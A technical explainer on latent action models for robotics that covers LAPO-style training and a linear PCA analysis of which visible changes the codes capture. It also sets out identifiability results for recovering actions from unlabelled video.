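# Latent action codes that record visible change rather than intended effect

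## How a latent action model turns video into codes

A latent action model is a neural network that turns video into a sequence of short codes, one for each step from a frame to a later frame. It infers each code from the frames alone, without any record of what the person or robot in the video was doing. Engineers then use the code as if it named an action. Most users are roboticists and people who build world models, programs that predict how a scene will change when an agent acts in it.

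Latent action models are appealing because human video is much more plentiful than robot recordings. Training a robot by imitation normally requires recordings that pair each camera image with an action label, the command the motors received at that moment. Collecting these recordings takes a physical robot, a person to steer it remotely, a prepared scene and many repetitions (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*). Among the robot datasets for which *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists hours, the longest is AgiBot-World, with about 2,900 hours, while the widely used DROID has 350. *DreamDojo*'s own collection of first-person human video, nearly all of it crowdsourced, has 44,711 hours.

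That video doesn't include commands. A cook's hand has no motor log, and Wang and colleagues add that images alone cannot fully determine the forces and contacts a robot would need to repeat the movement. A latent action model supplies an invented label in place of the missing commands.

### Two frames, a bottleneck and a prediction

Suppose a person wearing a head-mounted camera slides a full mug along a crowded shelf to make room for a plate, and we take two frames from the clip, $o_t$ from just before the slide and $o_{t+1}$ from just after. *Learning to Act without Actions* (Schmidt and Jiang, 2023) describes LAPO, the training method that most later systems modify.

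The inverse dynamics model receives both frames and outputs a code:

$$z_t = \mathrm{IDM}(o_t, o_{t+1})$$

The code then passes through a bottleneck, which limits how much information it can hold. On the other side sits the forward dynamics model. It receives the earlier frame and the code, but never the later frame, and has to predict that later frame:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = \mathrm{FDM}(o_t, z_t)$$

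The training loss is the squared error of the prediction,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{o}_{t+1} - o_{t+1} \rVert^2,$$

which for raw images means the squared difference at each pixel, added up over the picture. Gradient descent adjusts both networks together to make it smaller. (LAPO can also feed both networks a few still earlier frames as context.) No term in this loss mentions an action. A code is good, as far as training goes, if it helps the forward model get from the first picture to the second.

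Without a bottleneck, the inverse model could copy the whole later frame into the code and the forward model could copy it out again. The loss would be zero, but the code would be useless. The bottleneck limits the code's capacity, so encoding the colour of the shelf wastes space, because the forward model can already get that from $o_t$. The code therefore comes to hold the difference between the frames.

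There are two common ways to build one. LAPO uses vector quantization: the model keeps a codebook, a fixed-length list of vectors, and replaces the inverse model's output with the nearest entry. Only the choice of entry gets through, so a codebook of eight entries passes at most three bits per step. The other way keeps the code continuous and makes it noisy. Gao and colleagues train theirs to maximise, on average,

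$$\log p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, z_t) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid o_t, o_{t+1}) \,\|\, p(z_t)\big).$$

The first term is the prediction term again. The second is a penalty that grows as the distribution of codes $q$ for this pair of frames moves away from a fixed distribution $p$ that is the same for every pair. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for putting information in the code. With a higher $\beta$, the code keeps only facts that improve the prediction a lot.

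Schmidt and Jiang argue that the codes can resemble actions because, in a deterministic environment, the agent's true action is itself a very compact description of how one frame differs from the next. If pressing "right" is the only thing that changes the screen, a short code has little else to describe. They tested this on the 16 video games of the Procgen benchmark, and the codes often fell into clusters that closely matched the buttons the player had pressed, although the model had never seen a button press. The result depends on the environment, and the argument gets weaker with each additional thing in the picture that moves independently of the agent, as many things do in a kitchen.

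### From eight buttons to household video

Two systems from 2024 applied this method at a larger scale. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained *Genie* on 30,000 hours of footage from two-dimensional platform games and limited the codebook to eight entries, few enough for a person to play with. After training, they kept the codebook and discarded the rest of the latent action model. A player picks a number from 0 to 7, and a separate network generates the next frame to match. The player doesn't know at first what each number does, but its effect stayed consistent from one picture to another, and the team compares learning the numbers to learning the buttons on a new controller.

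*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (Ye, Jang and colleagues, 2024) applies latent action codes to robots. Its system, LAPA, compares frames a fixed interval apart and describes the change with four symbols, each from a vocabulary of eight, which makes 4,096 possible codes. One version was pretrained on 220,000 clips of people handling everyday objects, then fine-tuned on a small set of labelled robot demonstrations. On three tabletop tasks with a real arm, this version succeeded 34.0% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the same network without pretraining and 30.8% for OpenVLA, a model pretrained on labelled recordings of a different robot. So codes from human video transfer something useful to a robot arm with a gripper instead of hands. Two other findings bear on the gap between visible change and action. Shifts of camera viewpoint got their own codes. And on the pick-and-place task,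 a version pretrained on robot video reached the object more often than OpenVLA did (83% against 67%) but succeeded less often overall, mostly because it closed the gripper too early. Ye and colleagues suspect that 150 labelled demonstrations contain too few grasps to learn from.

Current systems keep the two networks but change other parts of the design, and many no longer predict pixels. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) pass each frame through V-JEPA 2, a pretrained video encoder with fixed weights, and train the forward model to predict the next frame's features, in the hope that these leave out some of the visual clutter. They trained on ordinary internet video and found that continuous codes, with their information limited by noise or sparsity, could represent a man walking into the room, but codebook entries could not do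 so properly.

Other methods add signals beyond the video. According to *RynnVLA-Latent* (2026), UniVLA used language to steer codes toward the task, and villa-X added prediction of the robot's own bodily state. In *EgoLAM*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) work with head-worn cameras, where a cup can cross the image because a hand pushed it or because the wearer turned. Either change helps predict the next frame, so during training they give the forward model the measured head motion as a separate input and add a loss that requires the code to reveal how both wrists moved. Once trained, the encoder needs only the two frames.

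The original LAPO loss from 2023 is still in use, along with the incentives it creates. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (Bu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 design choices under matched conditions. Among seven ways of learning the codes, plain LAPO had the highest average success rate, 73.3% across three simulated benchmarks. The second-best method, which simply compresses the difference between the two frames' features, reached 72.8%. Continuous codes did not win every comparison. When the tests altered the robot's starting position, codebooks did best, at 51.7% against 46.8% for the best continuous alternative.

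### What people do with the codes

The commonest use is as a target for a policy, the program that chooses an action from what the camera currently shows. The trained inverse model labels every step of the video with a code, and the policy learns to predict that code from the earlier frame alone, since a robot cannot look at the frame that follows its own action. A small decoder then translates codes into commands. *ELA* (2026) writes the split as

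$$\Pi(a_{t:t+k} \mid o_t) = \psi(a_{t:t+k} \mid z_t)\, \pi(z_t \mid o_t),$$

where $\pi$ picks the code and $\psi$ turns it into a sequence of robot commands. Only $\psi$ needs action labels. For LAPO's games about 200 labelled transitions were enough to beat a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that had practised for four million steps. LAPA is a variant: it discards the layer that outputs codes after pretraining and fits a new one that outputs robot commands directly. Either way the policy imitates whatever the codes describe. If a code partly describes a turn of the head, part of what the policy learns is to predict head turns.

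Codes also serve as inputs to world models. In Genie, a user plays inside the world model by choosing codes. Gao and colleagues use codes in place of actions while their model learns from human video, then reset the layer that takes in actions and retrain it with a particular robot's real commands. Garrido and colleagues keep their world model unchanged and train a small controller to convert known commands into codes.

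A third use, still mostly prospective, is to check a robot's movements before it makes them, which is possible when the policy emits a code first. Ye and colleagues already interpret codes by giving the forward model a code and a current image, then inspecting the picture it produces. A human overseer or an automatic monitor could do the same before each movement and block codes on a forbidden list. Genie's eight-entry codebook is already a restriction of this kind. In *From Video to Control*, Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) judge codes to be more explicit than policies that go straight from video to commands, but more opaque than a visual plan or a drawn trajectory. The difference between visible change and action matters most for this use, because decoding a code shows a predicted change in the picture, and anything the code leaves out is missing from that picture too.

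Researchers often check what a code contains with a linear probe, a linear predictor fitted to frozen codes to estimate a known quantity, such as the distance a wrist travelled. *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026) notes that the probe cannot recover information the code lacks, because the codes stay frozen and the probe is small. However, a poor score does not prove that the information is missing, since the code may contain it in a form that no linear predictor can read.

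### From intention to picture

Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity*, separate three things that the word "action" tends to run together. There is the command $a_t$: joint torques, say, or a button press. There is the physical change $\Delta s_t$ that follows in the world, and there is the visible change $\Delta x_t$ in the recorded frames. Uncontrolled sources $\xi_t$, such as a passer-by or a moving camera, enter along the way:

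$$\Delta s_t = F(s_t, a_t, \xi_t), \qquad \Delta x_t = R(s_t, \Delta s_t, \xi_t).$$

$F$ is the physics of the scene and $R$ is the camera's rendering of it. The uncontrolled sources appear in both formulas because a camera can change the picture even when nothing in front of it moves. A latent action model works backwards from $\Delta x_t$, and in general it cannot reverse the chain with certainty.

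People and robots issue commands to bring about an intended effect, so the intended effect comes before the command. The full order is intended effect, command, physical change, visible change, code.

On the shelf, the intended effect is a gap wide enough for a plate. The command is a pattern of muscle activity in the arm and hand. The mug slides and its shadow goes with it, some coffee slops over the rim, and the wearer's fingers press on the handle with a force that no pixel records directly. Behind the mug, out of view, a spoon drops off the far side of the shelf. Meanwhile the wearer's head turns a little and the whole view shifts. (The head turn fits the scheme awkwardly. The wearer's own neck muscles caused it, but as far as moving the mug is concerned it is camera motion.)

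The loss rewards a code for carrying something only if it helps to predict the later frame and the earlier frame does not already give it away. Applied to the shelf, with a loss on pixels, that gives:

| What happened | Link in the chain | Does the loss reward the code for carrying it? |
|---|---|---|
| The mug slides | Physical and visible change | Yes |
| Its shadow moves | Physical and visible change | Yes, but the forward model can infer most of it from the mug's new position |
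| Coffee slops over | Side effect, visible | Yes, weakly: it alters few pixels |
| The view shifts | Visible change made by the camera | Yes, strongly: it can alter pixels across the whole frame |
| Fingers grip the handle | Physical change, force unseen | No |
| The spoon falls | Side effect, unseen | No |
| The wearer wants room for a plate | Intended effect | No |

A code can still reflect the properties in the "no" rows indirectly. If full mugs in the training video nearly always go with a firm grip and a slow slide, a code that records the slow slide will also carry some information about the grip, and a probe may detect it. This information depends on a correlation in the data, so it is unreliable for a person who grips hard and moves fast. The same is true of purpose. A slide to make room for a plate and a slide to reach the sugar behind the mug can produce identical pairs of frames,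 and then the loss does not depend on which purpose the person had.

The items in the "yes" rows must share the code's limited capacity. Three bits cannot separately record how far the mug went, whether it spilled and which way the head turned. With so tight a bottleneck, training favors the items that most reduce prediction error, and recording a small turn of the head can easily reduce it more than recording what happened to the mug.

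## A linear model solved exactly: the code keeps the largest changes

Nobody can work out on paper which changes will end up in the code when the networks are deep. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) keeps the LAPO design but replaces both networks with linear maps, which can only rescale their inputs and add them together. The best possible code then has an exact formula, given by principal component analysis, a standard statistical method.

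### The setup

A frame is a list of numbers $o$. These could be pixel values, but features from a pretrained image encoder fit the model better. The command $a$ is a much shorter list. The next frame $o'$ is the earlier frame plus two changes:

$$o' = o + q + \varepsilon, \qquad q = Xa.$$

The controllable change $q$ is the change that the agent's command causes in the frame. A fixed matrix $X$ converts commands into changes, so a given command always adds the same change, whatever the frame. The exogenous change $\varepsilon$ is the change caused by everything else, such as a person walking past, a shaking camera or sensor noise.

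The inverse dynamics model computes the code as $z = Co + Do'$, and the forward dynamics model predicts the later frame as $\hat{o}' = Ao + Bz$. Training fits the matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ to minimize the average of $\lVert o' - \hat{o}' \rVert^2$. The only bottleneck is that $z$ has far fewer numbers than a frame.

### From prediction error to principal components

Substituting the formula for $o'$ into the prediction and collecting terms gives the error for one transition:

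$$o' - \hat{o}' = (I - A - BC - BD)\,o \;+\; (I - BD)(q + \varepsilon),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers as it is. Squaring this sum produces the square of each part and a cross term that multiplies them together. Zhang and colleagues assume at this stage that the changes are uncorrelated with the frame, meaning that the look of the shelf doesn't help to predict how the hand or the passer-by will move. The cross term then averages out to zero, and the loss is

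$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\lVert (I - A - BC - BD)\,o \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert (I - BD)(q + \varepsilon) \rVert^2.$$

The matrix $A$ appears only in the part that multiplies $o$. It is also unrestricted, because the forward model sees the whole earlier frame. Setting $A = I - BC - BD$ makes that part vanish, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\lVert (q + \varepsilon) - BD(q + \varepsilon) \rVert^2.$$

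$D$ compresses the total change into a few numbers, $B$ expands those numbers back into a full-length change, and the loss measures the difference between this reconstruction and the original change. The controllable and exogenous changes enter the loss only as a sum, so it does not depend on which of them the agent caused.

Principal component analysis compresses a list of numbers with as little squared error as possible. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe it as creating new uncorrelated variables that successively maximize variance, a measure of spread equal to the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose we measure the height and arm span of a thousand people and plot each person as a dot. The dots form a long thin cloud, since tall people mostly have long arms. If we can keep only one number per person, the best choice is the position along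 the cloud's long axis, because the dots differ most in that direction. This axis is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and with more than two measurements, further components are chosen in the same way.

In the linear latent action model each dot is the total change $q + \varepsilon$ in one transition. A code of $d_z$ numbers keeps the $d_z$ directions with the most variance. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component and a frame has $d_o$ numbers, the smallest possible loss is the variance in the directions the code drops:

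$$\mathcal{L}^* = \sum_{i = d_z + 1}^{d_o} \lambda_i.$$

Each number in the code need not correspond to a single component. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) explains that a linear network trained this way finds the space that the top components span but not the components themselves, because $B$ can undo any invertible mixing of the code. This is mostly harmless, because a linear decoder fitted to a few labelled examples can also undo the mixing.

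### A hand and a passer-by

Suppose only two things move near the shelf: the wearer's hand and a person walking past behind it. They move independently and affect separate parts of the frame. The hand's motion has variance 1 and the passer-by's has variance 4. The code is a single number.

If the code tracks the hand, the forward model has no information about the passer-by, and the loss is 4. If it tracks the passer-by, the loss is 1. A code that mixes the two, at an angle $\theta$ from the hand's direction towards the passer-by's, keeps $\cos^2\theta + 4\sin^2\theta$ of the total variance of 5, which is largest when the code tracks only the passer-by. Training therefore produces a code for the passer-by, and the remaining loss is the hand's variance.

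| Passer-by's variance | Loss if the code tracks the hand | Loss if the code tracks the passer-by | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | Code tracks the passer-by |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Any mixture is equally good |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | Code tracks the hand |

For raw pixels, variance depends on how many pixels change and by how much. A passer-by who changes four times as many pixels as the hand, each by the same amount, produces four times the variance. So does one who changes the same number of pixels by twice as much. The brightness of a passer-by's coat could therefore determine whether the code records the passer-by or the hand.

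In the top row, a linear probe for the hand's motion would do no better than guessing the average, even though the hand is always visible and the model has reached its lowest possible loss. Widening the code to two numbers makes room for the hand's motion, but the code still records the passer-by's motion too.

### The simulations

Zhang and colleagues checked the algebra with synthetic data. Frames had 128 numbers, commands had 8, and the combined action of other agents, where present, also had 8. To score a code, they froze the model and fitted linear predictors from the code to three targets: the controllable change, the exogenous change and the earlier frame. They divided each error by the target's variance, so 0 means perfect prediction and 1 means the code doesn't help predict the target. The score adds the errors for the exogenous change and the frame, then subtracts the error for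 the controllable change, so a perfect code scores 2.

With no exogenous change, the method works as intended. A code of at least 8 numbers brings the loss to zero, and a code of exactly 8 captures the whole command, up to the harmless mixing, even though the model is never given a command. A shorter code keeps only the command's highest-variance effects. This is the linear version of Schmidt and Jiang's argument about deterministic games.

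Independent noise, the kind a camera sensor produces, was nearly harmless. It adds the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, so the loss rises but the ranking of directions stays the same, and the code still captures the same directions. At a noise level of 0.5, half the strength of the signal, the score was almost as good as with no noise. The commands' variance is concentrated in 8 directions, while this noise is spread over all 128.

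Changes caused by other agents are more harmful, because they too are concentrated in a few directions. Zhang and colleagues write this exogenous change as $\varepsilon = Yb$, where $b$ is the other agents' actions and $Y$ maps them to a change in the frame. They tested standard deviations of 0.5 and 2.0, which correspond to the variances of 0.25 and 4 in the table above. At 0.5, the code captured the controllable change first, and 8 numbers remained the best length. At 2.0, it captured the other agents' effects first, and no choice of length kept them out. Zhang and colleagues suggest cleaning such data, for example by discarding clips in which the camera shakes.

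When the two kinds of change overlap, so that the columns of $Y$ are not orthogonal to those of $X$, the directions the code keeps tilt toward the exogenous change. Even a code that mostly follows the agent then records some of the change in the agent's surroundings.

### How a habit can drop out of the code

So far the frame has given no hint of what the agent would do next. In real recordings it usually does. A person steering a robot toward a cup moves the arm according to where the cup is, and cooks reach for the pan that is smoking. To cover this, Zhang and colleagues split the command into a part that depends on the frame and a part that doesn't:

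$$a = \Pi o + s.$$

Here $\Pi$ is the habit, a fixed rule from frames to commands, and $s$ is whatever the frame cannot predict. Putting this into the earlier formula for the error gives

$$o' - \hat{o}' = \big[\,I - A - BC - BD + (I - BD)X\Pi\,\big]\,o \;+\; (I - BD)(Xs + \varepsilon).$$

The matrix $A$ is still unrestricted, so it can again make the whole bracket zero, including the habit term. In effect, the forward model learns to predict the habitual movement from the earlier frame and needs no code for it. The problem then reduces to principal component analysis on $Xs + \varepsilon$, the unpredictable part of the agent's behaviour plus the exogenous change.

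Suppose that every morning the wearer slides the mug aside if it is where the plate should go. The hand's motion still has variance 1, but the forward model can now predict 0.9 of this from the frame. Encoding the hand would therefore reduce the prediction error by only 0.1, while encoding the passer-by would reduce it by 0.25, the full variance of the passer-by's motion. So training makes the code track the passer-by, although with the same variances it tracked the hand before. The code can omit the slide even though it is deliberate and the largest movement in the picture.

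If nobody walks past, the code records the hand again, but the code's meaning may have changed. One of the equally good solutions has a code that contains only $s$. In that solution, the usual slide gets a code near zero and a morning when the wearer leaves the mug alone gets a large one, so the code measures departures from routine.

This would be a problem for both policies and monitoring. A latent policy learns to predict codes from the current frame, but in this solution the codes contain only what the frame cannot predict, so the policy has nothing to learn. Real systems evidently don't go that far, since LAPA's robots did learn from codes. A monitor that blocks certain codes would have trouble with habitual movements, which may have no codes of their own. The forward model would show the mug sliding when given the frame and a code of zero, but blocking zero would also block every other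 routine movement.

In simulation, Zhang and colleagues varied how strongly the command depended on the frame. The more predictable the command was from the frame, the less information the code contained about it. They recommend collecting data in which behaviour is as random as possible, and warn that expert demonstrations may not be enough. That advice is hard to follow with household video, which mostly shows people doing familiar tasks.

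### What augmentation and a few labels repair

The linear model has another defect, which the derivation passed over. Rewriting the code in terms of the earlier frame and the change gives

$$z = (C + D)\,o + D(q + \varepsilon).$$

Any choice of $C$ gives the same loss, because $A$ can subtract whatever the code contributes about the earlier frame. So a code may mix the movement of the mug with the brightness of the shelf, and the same code would then stand for different movements in different kitchens. (In the simulations described so far, Zhang and colleagues avoided this by scoring a substitute code, computed from the predicted change alone.)

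The repair comes from IGOR, a latent action model from 2024 that crops its training images at random. It applies one crop to both frames on their way into the inverse model, and a separately drawn crop to the forward model's input and target. In the linear version, Zhang and colleagues add a random vector $\kappa_1$ to both of the inverse model's frames and another, $\kappa_2$, to the forward model's input and target. The loss gains the terms

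$$\mathbb{E}\lVert B(C + D)\kappa_1 \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert (I - A)\kappa_2 \rVert^2.$$

Both are zero when $C = -D$ and $A = I$. The code is then $D(o' - o)$, which depends only on the change. Random vectors with a tenth of the frame's variance greatly improved the scores.

The proof assumes additive changes that are uncorrelated with the frame. If behaviour is predictable, Zhang and colleagues claim only that augmentation encourages the same solution. Augmentation may also help with habits, because a forward model with $A = I$ can no longer predict the slide on its own, but the proof does not cover that case. Augmentation doesn't help with the passer-by, because minimising the remaining loss is still the same principal component analysis, and the code still captures whatever has the most variance first.

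Keeping the passer-by out takes some information about what the agent actually did. Zhang and colleagues add a linear predictor $E$ that estimates the command from the code, and they penalize its error on the transitions that have action labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_a = \mathbb{E}\lVert o' - \hat{o}' \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Ez - a \rVert^2.$$

In their proof, the weight $\lambda$ is the fraction of transitions that are labelled. In the limit as $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the code captures the controllable change perfectly and none of the exogenous change. They call this limit artificial, and $\lambda$ cannot reach it because a fraction cannot exceed 1. In simulation with augmentation, labels for 1% of the data were enough to restore codes that other agents had degraded.

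The theorem doesn't explain why so few labels sufficed. With the one-number code and a passer-by of variance 4, tracking the hand gives a prediction error of 4 and no label error, while tracking the passer-by gives a prediction error of 1 and a weighted label error of $\lambda$. Tracking the hand therefore gives the lower total only if $\lambda$ is greater than 3, and with a weight of 0.01 the code would still track the passer-by. The simulation's success presumably depends on the length of its code and on how it scaled the two errors against each other, so the 1% figure may not apply to other settings. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) reports that in deep models with distracting backgrounds, labels on 2.5% of the data recovered almost half the performance of imitation with every label.

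The proof needs three conditions beyond those for augmentation. The code must be at least as long as the command. The labelled transitions must be a random sample of the same video, which is realistic for robot recordings with some missing logs but not for video of a cook's hands. Finally, the exogenous change must be at right angles to every change the agent's commands can make to the frame. A passer-by in the background roughly satisfies this last condition, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for background disturbances around a tabletop task. A turn of the head shifts the pixels of the hand and the mug along with everything else, so it violates the condition.

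### Limits of the linear setting

The fixed matrix $X$ is the least realistic part of the model. When a mug is pushed, its color and starting position affect which pixels change and by how much. Changes also don't simply add up when a passer-by disappears behind the mug. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to an explicit exogenous state in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*. They find the same contamination in a small nonlinear model with non-additive noise and an agent that follows a fixed route.

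Which change is largest also depends on how the frame is represented. An encoder that responds strongly to hands and weakly to backgrounds can reverse the ranking of the hand and the passer-by for the same video. With pretrained features, the ranking therefore depends on an encoder trained for another purpose. A change that does not alter the frames has zero variance under any encoder, so even a longer code cannot capture it.

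Deep networks could do better than the linear model, because a deep inverse model can recognise a hand in ways that no weighted sum of pixels can. They could also do worse, because a deep forward model can learn far more complicated habits than a fixed matrix can, and may absorb more of the agent's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their model and working systems, and propose the linear version as a quick testbed for new training methods.

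Zhang and colleagues limit how many numbers the code has. They leave codebooks like Genie's, which limit how many different codes there are, to future work. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) analyses discrete codes and suggests why they perform well in practice.

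## When unlabelled video determines the action

The linear model shows what one training objective puts into the code. A better objective might do better, but in general no method can recover the action from frames alone, because different actions can produce exactly the same video. Recovery is provably possible if the video meets certain extra conditions.

### Two steps with no unique inverse

Nam and colleagues trace the problem to the two functions that turn a command into a picture, the physics $F$ and the camera's rendering $R$. Both are many-to-one, so different inputs can give the same output. Their simplest example is squaring, where an output of 1 could come from 1 or −1.

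For the rendering, this means that two different physical changes can look the same:

$$R(s_t, \Delta s^{(1)}, \xi_t) = R(s_t, \Delta s^{(2)}, \xi_t) \quad \text{although} \quad \Delta s^{(1)} \neq \Delta s^{(2)}.$$

If the wearer turns a plain cup without a handle on the spot, the cup looks just as it would if nobody had touched it. For the physics, different mixtures of action and outside cause can produce the same physical change:

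$$F(s_t, a^{(1)}, \xi^{(1)}) = F(s_t, a^{(2)}, \xi^{(2)}).$$

A mug may slide ten centimetres because the wearer pushed it, or because the wearer pushed half as hard while someone else pulled. Even an exact measurement of how far the mug moved does not distinguish the two cases.

Outside causes are a problem even when the video shows everything. Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, describe an image of $N \times N$ identical mazes. The player controls one maze, and other agents move in the rest. Without a record of the player's commands, nobody can tell which maze is the player's. A program that summarises the video must therefore track all of them, and the number of possible configurations grows exponentially with the number of mazes. The paper proves a limit for any method that learns a compact description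 of frames from video alone and then freezes it. For each such method, there is an environment in which a policy built on the description stays worse than the best policy by a fixed margin, however much video the method had and however long the policy practises. Efficient learning would be possible with recorded commands. Misra and colleagues add that latent actions can capture outside motion whenever it predicts the next frame better than the agent's action does, as also happens in the linear model.

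### A mug that goes left half the time

Suppose the mug stands in the middle of an empty shelf and the wearer's hand is below the edge of the picture. Many clips start from this same frame. In half of them the mug ends up on the left, and in half on the right. If $\pi(a)$ is how often the wearer chooses action $a$, then

$$P(\text{left}) = \sum_a P(\text{left} \mid a)\,\pi(a),$$

and at least three accounts give the observed 50%:

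| Account | Action A sends the mug left | Action B sends the mug left | How often the wearer chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions with certain results | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Two unreliable actions | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| One action with a random result | 50% | (no action B) | 100% |

In *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, Schur (2026) uses the numbers in the first two rows to prove that video of this kind does not determine the actions. In the third row, the wearer always gives the mug the same push, and the mug skids to one side or the other. More clips would only make the estimate of that 50% more exact.

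A latent action model would learn much the same codes under all three accounts, one for left and one for right, because the loss is lower when the codes distinguish the outcomes. These codes correspond to actions under the first account but only to chance outcomes under the third, where a robot whose policy outputs the code for "left" has no command that reliably moves the mug left.

### When every action has a certain result

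Lachapelle rules out the second and third accounts by assuming that the next frame is a fixed function of the current frame and the action, $o_{t+1} = g(o_t, a_t)$, and that there are $k$ discrete actions. Under these assumptions, if the mug can go either way from the same frame, the wearer must have two different actions.

The learned codes could still match those actions badly. On the upper shelf, code 1 might mean left and code 2 right, with the meanings swapped on the lower shelf. The forward model's predictions would still be perfect, because its input shows which shelf it is. Lachapelle therefore requires each action to have the same code in every frame, and no two actions to share a code. A decoder then only has to learn one fixed mapping from codes to commands, which should take fewer labelled examples than learning a mapping that varies with the frame.

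The theorem is about a variant of LAPO in which the inverse model assigns a probability $q(z \mid o_t, o_{t+1})$ to each code $z$ in the codebook. Training minimizes the average of

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\lVert o_{t+1} - \mathrm{FDM}(o_t, z) \rVert^2 + \beta H(q).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how spread out the probabilities are, and is zero only when a single code has all of it. With unlimited data and at least $k$ codes, every optimal solution has the desired properties if:

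- a small change in the current frame makes only a small change in the result of each action;
- different actions lead to different next frames, whatever the current frame;
- the frames in which people take a given action form one connected region, with no gaps;
- any two actions have at least one frame in common where either may occur.

The proof starts from the fact that a loss of zero is achievable, so both terms are zero at the optimum. Zero entropy means that the probability of giving code 1 to a left push is either 0 or 1 in every frame where left pushes occur. The theorem only admits inverse models for which this probability varies continuously with the frame. It therefore cannot get from 0 to 1 without passing through the values in between, so over a connected region it must stay at 0 or stay at 1, and left pushes have the same code throughout. Right pushes must have a different code,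 because if the two shared one, the forward model would have to predict two different next frames from identical inputs in a frame where both occur, and the loss could not be zero.

If the video never shows the mug anywhere between the two shelves, that gap splits the frames into two separate regions, and the code that means a left push in one region could mean a right push in the other. The last condition concerns habits. If the wearer always pushes left on the upper shelf and right on the lower one, the forward model can predict the push from the frame, so one code can represent both pushes. The linear model lost habitual movements in the same way.

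Lachapelle also uses this to explain why discrete codes do well in practice. A discrete code can only jump between values, so it can't drift gradually as the frame changes the way a continuous code can. However, the standard codebook method picks the nearest entry instead of assigning probabilities, and Lachapelle conjectures that it can jump in the middle of a connected region. So the theorem supports discrete codes but doesn't quite cover the systems that use them. *World Action Verifier* (2026) applies the result to transitions in only part of the scene's state, and its proof depends on similar conditions.

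### People with different habits

Schur allows actions to have random results but requires a different kind of information, which is who is acting in each clip. Suppose a television's channel keeps changing. If it changes equally often whoever is watching, the set is probably faulty. If the rate depends on the viewer, the viewers' actions must be affecting the television, provided that viewers can't affect it in any other way. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2025), in *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets*, had already compared unlabelled recordings of two agents to find the part of the scene that an agent controls. In the grid of mazes, only the controlled maze would behave differently when the player changed.

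Suppose Ana and Ben use the same shelf and start from the same frame, but Ana's mug goes left 90% of the time and Ben's 20%. The third account, a single action with a random result, would give both the same percentage, so the comparison rules it out.

It does not yet determine the actions. If action A sends the mug left with probability $p$ and action B with a smaller probability $q$, Ana's and Ben's percentages are both weighted averages of $p$ and $q$. Any $p$ of at least 0.9 fits, together with any $q$ of at most 0.2:

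| A sends the mug left | B sends the mug left | Ana chooses A | Ben chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 90% | 20% |
| 95% | 10% | 94% | 12% |
| 90% | 20% | 100% | 0% |

Schur chooses among such accounts by minimum volume. Each account has a matrix $T$ whose columns are the outcome probabilities of each action, and Schur selects the account with the smallest $\det(T^\top T)$, which is the one whose actions differ least in their effects. Here the determinant is $(p - q)^2$, so the rule selects the bottom row. If the result of each push is in fact certain, the top row is true and the rule selects the wrong account.

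The theorem avoids this error by requiring people's habits to be different enough from one another, or "sufficiently scattered". *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025) explains that with two actions, one person must always choose A and another must always choose B. Ana and Ben don't meet this condition, but adding one person who always pushes left and another who always pushes right would meet it. (Without the minimum-volume rule, a unique answer also requires each action to have an outcome that the other never produces, according to *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022).) Zhang and colleagues recommended behaviour that is as random as possible, but this theorem needs completely predictable people who do opposite things.

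With $k \ge 3$ actions, nobody has to stick to a single action, but each action needs at least $k - 1$ people who never choose it in that frame. Measurement error also becomes a problem with this many actions, because percentages estimated from a limited number of clips are slightly off. Barbarino and colleagues note that under the basic condition even a tiny error can move the minimum-volume answer far from the truth. They prove that a stricter version of the condition limits how far the answer can move.

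When the conditions hold, the method recovers each action's effects and each person's habits up to relabelling. For example, it can find that there are two actions and what each does, but which one is called A is arbitrary. The theorem treats each frame separately, so the labels could in principle swap between frames. Schur rules this out much as Lachapelle does. If effects vary continuously over a connected set of frames and no two actions have the same effect in any frame, a swap would require a jump in the effects, so one labelling holds in every frame. A few labelled examples then attach the real names.

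The size of a change doesn't matter here, unlike in the linear model. A passer-by who appears equally often behind Ana and Ben counts as randomness in the scene, no matter how many pixels change. Schur proposes a training loss based on the theorem but reports no experiments with it. The loss combines fit to the data, a volume penalty and a penalty on habits that are too similar.

### Actions with the same visible outcome

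Neither theorem separates two actions that look the same. A firm grip and a loose grip that slide the mug equally far violate Lachapelle's second condition. Schur states that nothing can distinguish such actions in that frame, and recovers their total probability instead. If Ana slides the mug left with a firm grip 60% of the time and with a loose grip 30% of the time, the method can at most find a single leftward action that she chooses 90% of the time. A longer code or more of the same video would not separate the two grips.

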